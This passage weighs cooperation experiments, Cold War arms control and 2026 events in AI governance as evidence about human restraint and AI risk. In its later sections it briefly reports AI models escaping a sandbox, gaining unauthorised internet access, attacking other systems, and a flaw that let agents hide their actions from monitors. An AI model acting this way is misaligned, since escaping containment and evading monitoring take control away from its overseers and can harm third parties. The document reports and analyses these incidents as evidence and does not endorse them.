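The public goods game tests whether people cooperate when they could benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Four players get 20 tokens each and can put any number of them into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

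Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had players choose how much to contribute to a public good in each of ten rounds. By the last round, 53% to 75% of them contributed nothing and the rest contributed little. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, found a reason for the decline other than selfishness. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be down to about 4 each by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to contribute nothing.

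Fehr and Gächter then let players see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Many players paid to punish people they wouldn't meet again, which purely selfish players would never do. As Sigmund (2007) points out, these punishers know that only other people will benefit if the target reforms. Average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what players had. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round.

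*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports some of this willingness to punish in all 15 of the diverse populations studied, not just among students in rich countries. The amount varied widely.

However, punishment doesn't always help. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same kind of game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Here each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

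| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat cooperated slightly more than students in Boston when players could not punish each other, but once they could, the Boston students contributed nearly twice as much as the Muscat students. Herrmann and colleagues attribute such differences largely to antisocial punishment, in which players punish people who contributed as much as they did or more. This occurred in all 16 cities, and in some of them players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders, perhaps in revenge for punishment they had received earlier. Punishment clearly increased cooperation in at most 11 of the cities.

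Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is a correlation across only 16 groups of students, so it can't show causation. But the students were similar in age and class and played by the same rules, so a universal human nature can't easily explain the large differences in cooperation.

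These results matter for the remedies Davidson and his colleagues propose against AI-enabled coups, which rely on people to enforce rules against one another. An engineer who reports a hidden loyalty in a model makes some personal sacrifice to help the public. Her colleagues might admire her for it, or punish her as some students punished generous contributors. Whether she reports it could therefore depend as much on her employer's culture as on her own honesty.

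### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Unlike players in laboratory games, the people tested in the best-known field experiment on honesty did not know they were being studied. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. At the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, an assistant said he had found the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The researchers then waited 100 days to see who would email the owner.

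People wrote to the owner about 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. If people are selfish, the money should have made them less likely to write. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets contained $94.15, and people reported these even more often.

Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish reasons why people were more likely to return wallets with more money. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in American states' laws on lost property didn't explain it, and people didn't expect a bigger reward for returning more money. The finders also didn't report the wallets and keep the cash. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back over 98% of the money.

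They concluded that people had two other motives. One was concern for the owner, since people were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that held a key, which was useless to anyone else. The other was a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

The researchers also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States. The actual rates in the table are for the three countries where the researchers tested all three amounts.

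| Money in the wallet | Actually reported | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Most of the public (64%) expected people to be less likely to report a lost wallet if it held more money, and only 18% expected the opposite. Among economists, 49% expected fewer reports and 29% expected more. Alain Cohn told the University of Zurich's news service, "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish." His figures only partly support this. The public underestimated how many people would report a wallet with a lot of money in it, but greatly overestimated how many would report one with no money. Averaged over the three amounts, the public predicted a reporting rate of about 64%, and the actual rate was about 60%, so people mostly misjudged what motivates others rather than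 how often others behave well.

The differences between countries are less certain than the effect of money. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and China had the lowest rate for wallets without money, at 7%. But most people in China seldom use email. In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing, with a code that let the finder contact the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and 59.3% were reported. They warn against comparing this rate directly with the 7%, because the experiments differed in other ways too, including messages on some wallets that encouraged people to return them.

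FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* lists one replication, a study in China (Yang et al., 2023), and classes its outcome as mixed. Yang's team found a rate of email replies similar to the original study's, but they also counted how many wallets they could recover, and by that measure people in China were much more honest than the original study suggested. Many people had simply not sent an email, so a researcher who relied on the reply rate alone might have wrongly concluded that Chinese people are unusually dishonest.

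Hung's group found another possible reason why people are more likely to report a wallet that contains money. In an online experiment, Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when the wallet held no money than when it held a lot. If finders elsewhere think the same way, caution may explain some of the effect that Cohn's group attributed to honesty.

People's general opinions about others may contain some truth, at least about their own country. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues found in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* that the level of general trust people expressed in a country's surveys correlated strongly with how often people there reported lost wallets.

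### What people do with power over others

Most arguments about AI misuse depend more on what people do with power than on whether a hotel receptionist returns a lost wallet. Some of the same experiments gave players a little power over each other. Players in dictator games were less generous when they could also take money from the other player, and in every city some players who were able to punish others used it on people who had done nothing wrong. In both cases, people abused anonymous power over strangers when very little was at stake.

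In another version of Fehr and Rockenbach's game, an investor could threaten the trustee by deciding in advance to fine him 4 units if he returned less than the investor asked for. Thirty of the 45 investors chose the fine. They ended up with 9.2 units on average, compared with 13.8 for those who declined it. Some of this gap arose because the investors who chose the fine had invested less, but the fine still reduced the amount returned after Fehr and Rockenbach accounted for this.

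The fine reduced trustees' repayments most when investors also asked for more than an equal split. Trustees then returned only 22% of the tripled money, compared with 60% when investors asked for that much but declined to use the fine. These groups were small, but a second experiment with 50 pairs had similar results. The new investors had seen how badly the fine had worked, yet 34 of the 50 chose it. Fehr and Rockenbach think these investors wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.

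Strict rules could make AI companies less willing to report problems voluntarily if the companies think the rules mainly serve the regulator or a competitor. This would matter most for problems that an inspector is unlikely to find without the company's help. Someone who thinks AI companies are selfish might overlook this and conclude that the strictest rules are the safest.

These experiments can't show whether power corrupts the people who run companies and governments. Their participants hadn't sought power or held it for long, so the results can't tell us what ten years in office do to someone, or whether people who compete for high office were different to begin with.

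Even a small difference between people who seek power and everyone else could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people would badly abuse great power, and that they are five times as likely as others to obtain it because they want it more. About 9% of powerful people would then be abusers. If voters and company boards recognised and rejected half of them, the share would fall to about 5%. A researcher who measured honesty in the general population would find the 2% but miss the higher share among powerful people.

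A better test of whether power changes people would compare candidates who narrowly won an important post with those who narrowly lost, measuring both groups' conduct before and after the election. The losers would also have sought power, so a later difference between the groups would suggest that holding power had changed the winners. A researcher could also compare both groups with similar people who never ran, to find out whether power-seekers differ from other people.

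### Why the average may not settle it

A powerful technology can be dangerous when many people use it, even if most of them are honest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use AI for mass harm. A billion users would then include about a thousand such people. If each of them independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

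No experiment described here could measure such a rare motive. If a fraction r of people would do something, the chance of seeing nobody do it among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once r is more than about 3/n. So even if Cohn's group had tested all 17,303 recipients for a wish to cause mass harm and found nobody, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 5,800, or over 170,000 people among a billion users. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would have to test about three million people without finding a case.

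The argument from rare actors also has limits. It assumes that AI gives a lone user the means to do great harm, which is a claim about technology and safeguards. A person who wants to cause mass harm may also be too disorganised to carry out a plan, even with help. In the example, safeguards that cut each attacker's chance of success to one in 10,000 would reduce the overall risk from 63% to about 10%. Cutting the number of attackers by 90% would have the same effect, but a company can improve its safeguards more easily than it can reduce the number of attackers among a billion people.

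Ordinary decency matters much more when an attack needs many helpers. Suppose a coup needs 50 people to cooperate, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal would stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI replaces 45 of the helpers, the chance that none of the remaining five refuses is 59%, even though each is as likely to refuse as before. This is why Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials.

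That calculation treats the refusals as independent. The public goods games suggest that they might not be, because many people cooperate only if others do. An officer may obey because his colleagues are obeying, or find it easier to refuse once one of them has. Fifty helpers might then behave more like a few groups than fifty separate people, and offer less protection than the calculation implies.

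### Which beliefs survive

People sometimes act unselfishly even when they could get away with being selfish. Most trustees returned money they could have kept, and people who found a wallet were more honest when it held more money. The wallet result also shows that greater temptation doesn't always make people less honest, though what people do with a wallet holding $94 is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could control a government.

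The experiments also contradict the claim that people are decent whatever others do. In the public goods games, cooperation declined when players couldn't punish free riders, and in some cities it didn't recover when they could. The results are consistent with a more modest claim, that many people will give up a little to treat strangers fairly, especially if they expect others to do the same. They are also consistent with a modest version of the cynical belief, that a minority will exploit whatever trust they are given, as about a fifth of the trustees did. The experiments don't settle whether power corrupts nearly everyone, because they tested only minor powers that nobody had competed for.

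The experiments give only partial support to each of Sowell's visions. The effect of punishment in Boston and Melbourne fits the constrained view that good behaviour depends on incentives. Its failure in Athens and Muscat suggests that how well incentives work also depends on norms. Norms differ between societies, so presumably they can change, as people with the unconstrained vision hope. But the experiments don't show how to change them, or whether anyone could do so before AI becomes more powerful.

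Thinking well of people is therefore compatible with wanting strict limits on AI that would let one user do enormous harm. Someone who thinks badly of people should still value arrangements that require many people's consent, because a refusal becomes more likely as more people must consent, even if each person has only a small chance of refusing.

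## What does history say about restraint between rivals?

The best evidence about governments is what they did when they could either arm or agree not to. Laboratory games are weaker evidence because their players risk a few dollars, while a government that gives up a weapon may be risking its country's survival. Each school of thought about international politics implies predictions about agreements on dangerous technology, and the Cold War tested several of them.

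### What each school predicts

Realists expect states to keep an agreement only while it suits them, so they expect agreements to cover weapons that nobody much wants and to break down when the balance of power changes. Liberal institutionalists expect rivals to give up even useful weapons if inspectors can catch cheating early. Constructivists expect agreements to follow a change in ideas, such as a new revulsion against a weapon or a new view of the enemy.

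Realists and liberal institutionalists both expect an unverified ban on a useful weapon to fail, so such a failure isn't evidence for one view over the other. They disagree most about whether a ban can hold when inspectors can verify it and both rivals value the weapon.

### The missile gap

The missile gap shows what can happen without an agreement. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would take the lead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this gap. By the autumn of 1961 his government knew, and had announced, that the United States was well ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, then built enough long-range ones to overtake the United States by about 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that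 the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Doves can fairly cite this as an example of Jervis's spiral. Hawks can reply that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he didn't have, and that fear alone doesn't explain why his government secretly shipped missiles to Cuba. The episode doesn't settle which of them is right about Soviet motives, but it does show that a government can overestimate a rival's progress in a race by a factor of a hundred. That is a reason to be cautious about confident claims that China is racing to superintelligence.

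### Three nuclear treaties

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. They had informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory.

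After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested nuclear weapons above ground again. But the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, by testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Every school of international relations can explain this result, because the signatories gave up little of military value, could easily check on one another, and faced publics afraid of fallout.

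The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy had feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Yet the treaty is mainly an example of rivals cooperating to restrain everyone else, as Cowen expects the United States and China to do with AI. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. Inspections also had gaps at first. Inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member, until after the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

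The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best test of the disagreement between realists and liberal institutionalists. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which both sides had recently deployed at great expense. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, though Soviet leaders had for decades treated such inspections as spying.

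This is good evidence that bitter rivals can give up weapons they value when they can check on each other. But several things changed at once. NATO had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev thought about security very differently from his predecessors. Hawks credit the missiles and constructivists credit Gorbachev's ideas, but we can't test what would have happened without one of these changes.

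The treaty ended as realists would expect. Russian officials complained that it denied them missiles that countries such as China were free to build. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Liberal institutionalists can point out that the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, years before the alleged violation.

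### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had little left to give up, because Richard Nixon had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

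This is strong evidence against trusting a rival's signature alone. It doesn't show that inspected agreements fail, since this one had no inspectors. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. If many Soviet officials believed this, the lack of inspections not only let the Soviet Union cheat but also kept the United States from proving that it hadn't.

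### Do arms races lead to war?

A few famous cases can support almost any theory, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many disputes. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers since 1816. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that he had counted each world war once for every pair of countries that fought each other. When Paul Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and measured arms races differently, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up.

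Both studies covered only countries already in a dispute, so they could not show whether arms races cause or prevent disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying long-standing rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

So the evidence leans towards the doves, but less than Wallace's figures suggest. Governments build up their forces when they already expect a war, which would produce the same pattern even if weapons made no difference. All these studies also measure military spending or forces, while most spending on AI comes from companies that want customers.

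### Why a good record of compliance proves little

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this is weak evidence that treaties restrain states, because many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. States also choose whether to sign, and because of this selection effect, comparing signatories with states that refuse can make an ineffective treaty look effective.

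Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 states don't want to build a certain weapon and 20 intend to build it. Of the first group, 76 sign a ban, as do 4 of the second, but the ban changes nobody's behaviour. Then 4 of the 80 signatories (5%) build the weapon, compared with 16 of the 20 non-signatories (80%). The ban seems to have cut the rate by 75 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

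Researchers can partly correct for this by estimating how likely each state was to sign. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty had some effect of its own. Their correction depends on how well researchers can infer what governments wanted before they signed.

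Compliance also varies with who is able to break the rules. In a 2007 study of the laws of war, James Morrow found that states kept rules on chemical and biological weapons better than rules on treating prisoners and civilians. Governments can control their stocks of gas more easily than they can stop individual soldiers from shooting prisoners.

### Experts with one big theory

A committed realist can explain all of these cases. The realist would say that the test ban lasted because its parties gave up little, that the INF Treaty succeeded because the Soviet Union was weak and ended when Russia recovered, and that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention because it could. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that can explain any outcome afterwards may not help much in predicting the next one.

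In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested the accuracy of tens of thousands of forecasts he had collected since the 1980s from 284 experts who were paid to comment on politics or economics. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ones. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but less accurate than simple statistical models. Hedgehogs did particularly badly at long-range forecasts about their own subject, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit.

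Tetlock also recorded whether his experts were on the left or the right, and whether they were closer to realism or institutionalism. Their accuracy had much less to do with these views than with how they reasoned. Someone trying to predict the AI race will therefore probably do better by asking what each school implies about a particular agreement, and changing their mind when those implications turn out wrong, than by first choosing the correct school. However, Tetlock's experts forecast ordinary political and economic events, and a transition to machines more capable than people might be too unusual for his results to apply.

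### How AI differs from missiles

INF inspectors could stand outside a factory and measure what came out. But an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, though the data centres that train the largest models are easy to see. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a similar kind of inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.

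A pilot review at OpenAI suggests that this can work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI had also allowed the review voluntarily. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American evaluator, so a review between the two countries would have to include evaluators both trust.

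Governments controlled the missiles they negotiated over, but private companies develop the leading AI models. An American president who promises China that the United States will hold back therefore has to make several competing companies hold back. Morrow's findings suggest that such promises are harder to keep when more people can break them.

AI also has enormous civilian value, so restraint means giving up more than it did with missiles. The nearest precedents are nuclear power and biology. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, could pass for a drug company because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building the bomb. China might welcome a similar bargain, since its government has proposed that every country should share in AI's benefits and that no country should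 be left behind (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

The greatest difference from nuclear arms control may be speed. The INF Treaty took six years from the first talks to signature. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. If he is roughly right, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the 1980s would come too late. Governments would have to start with informal steps, which are easier both to take and to abandon.

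### Companies that paused in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly strong evidence against the belief that good intentions are enough, because Anthropic had emphasised its caution more than most companies and still decided that it couldn't stop alone. It doesn't favour realists over liberal institutionalists, because both would expect a company to give up a promise that held it back when no regulator enforced it and no competitor had matched it.

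Several pauses followed in the summer. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, after incidents of its own. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

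These pauses count against the bleakest view of the race, that no leading company would stop for anything. But pausing after an accident is different from showing restraint towards a rival. Even without competitors, a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers has good reasons to stop and repair its systems, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its own network. OpenAI spent part of the September pause using agents to attack its own defences, and resumed once it had fixed the weaknesses they found.

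Such a pause should do little to change anyone's mind, as an example with invented probabilities shows. If a company that would hold back for the common good has a 90% chance of pausing after an escape, and a company that only protects itself has a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. An observer who thought there was a 40% chance that the company would hold back for the common good should raise that to about 46% after seeing it pause.

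Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is more informative. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off the main training until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on the post said that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

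If a public-spirited company has a 30% chance of making such a delay without an accident and a self-protective one has a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio is 3. The same observer would then raise their estimate that the company is public-spirited from 40% to about 67%. There are still reasons for doubt. Anthropic itself gave the account of its motive, and it benefits from looking responsible. Better protection against theft also protects its business, and it can start training again whenever it likes.

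Despite the delay, Amodei has not given up on winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a leader's good practices because employees and customers want them. He reports that competitors took more interest in a practice after several recruits cited it to them as their reason for choosing Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that a company that races to lead on safety also encourages others to race. He thinks that is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

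Competitors' responses would be better evidence about restraint between rivals than what Anthropic does alone. Lotz reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a matching delay would be a much bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than a statement. Neither company's behaviour is much evidence about Chinese companies, which operate under different laws and a different government.

### The White House accord

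On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called this "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

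The signatures are very weak evidence for any view, because refusing would have been embarrassing and signing required almost no sacrifice. Downs and his co-authors would expect the companies to comply for the same reason. Details added on December 3 make the accord easier to test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to set up minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027. Meeting these dates would show that companies can keep modest promises without a law. A company that delayed a profitable model because of an auditor's findings would provide much stronger evidence.

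### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue on September 25. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also create a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

The two governments seem to have met that deadline. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a November speech that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on November 19.

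The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles for decades. This is some evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI in at least some ways, which few people dispute. Even a government trying to win an AI race wants to know whether a cyberattack on its power grid is deliberate or the work of a rival's runaway agents.

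After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries kept to this, it would reduce the danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, of machines hurrying governments into war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi says more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

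Selection effects are another reason for caution, because each president may have promised only what he already intended. Neither is likely to want a machine to start a war without him. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement has no inspections. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A commander who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still "involved", and satellite images could not show whether he had thought about it.

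The United States continued to compete while it talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. These actions and statements fit realism better than any other school. They are also moderately strong evidence that a treaty with inspectors won't come soon, though Reagan built up American forces for years before he signed the INF Treaty.

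George Chen, a consultant interviewed for The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the United States and China might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Cold War governments did something similar when they banned the nuclear tests they could detect and left the rest for later. This approach can work, but early agreements give little evidence about whether governments can settle harder issues, because negotiators chose the first issues for being easy.

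Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A written version of the Shenzhen agreement would be modest evidence that the two governments take it seriously. Letting each other's specialists test models before release would be much stronger evidence for the liberal institutionalists, because each side would have to reveal something valuable and accept that the other might find a reason to delay the release.
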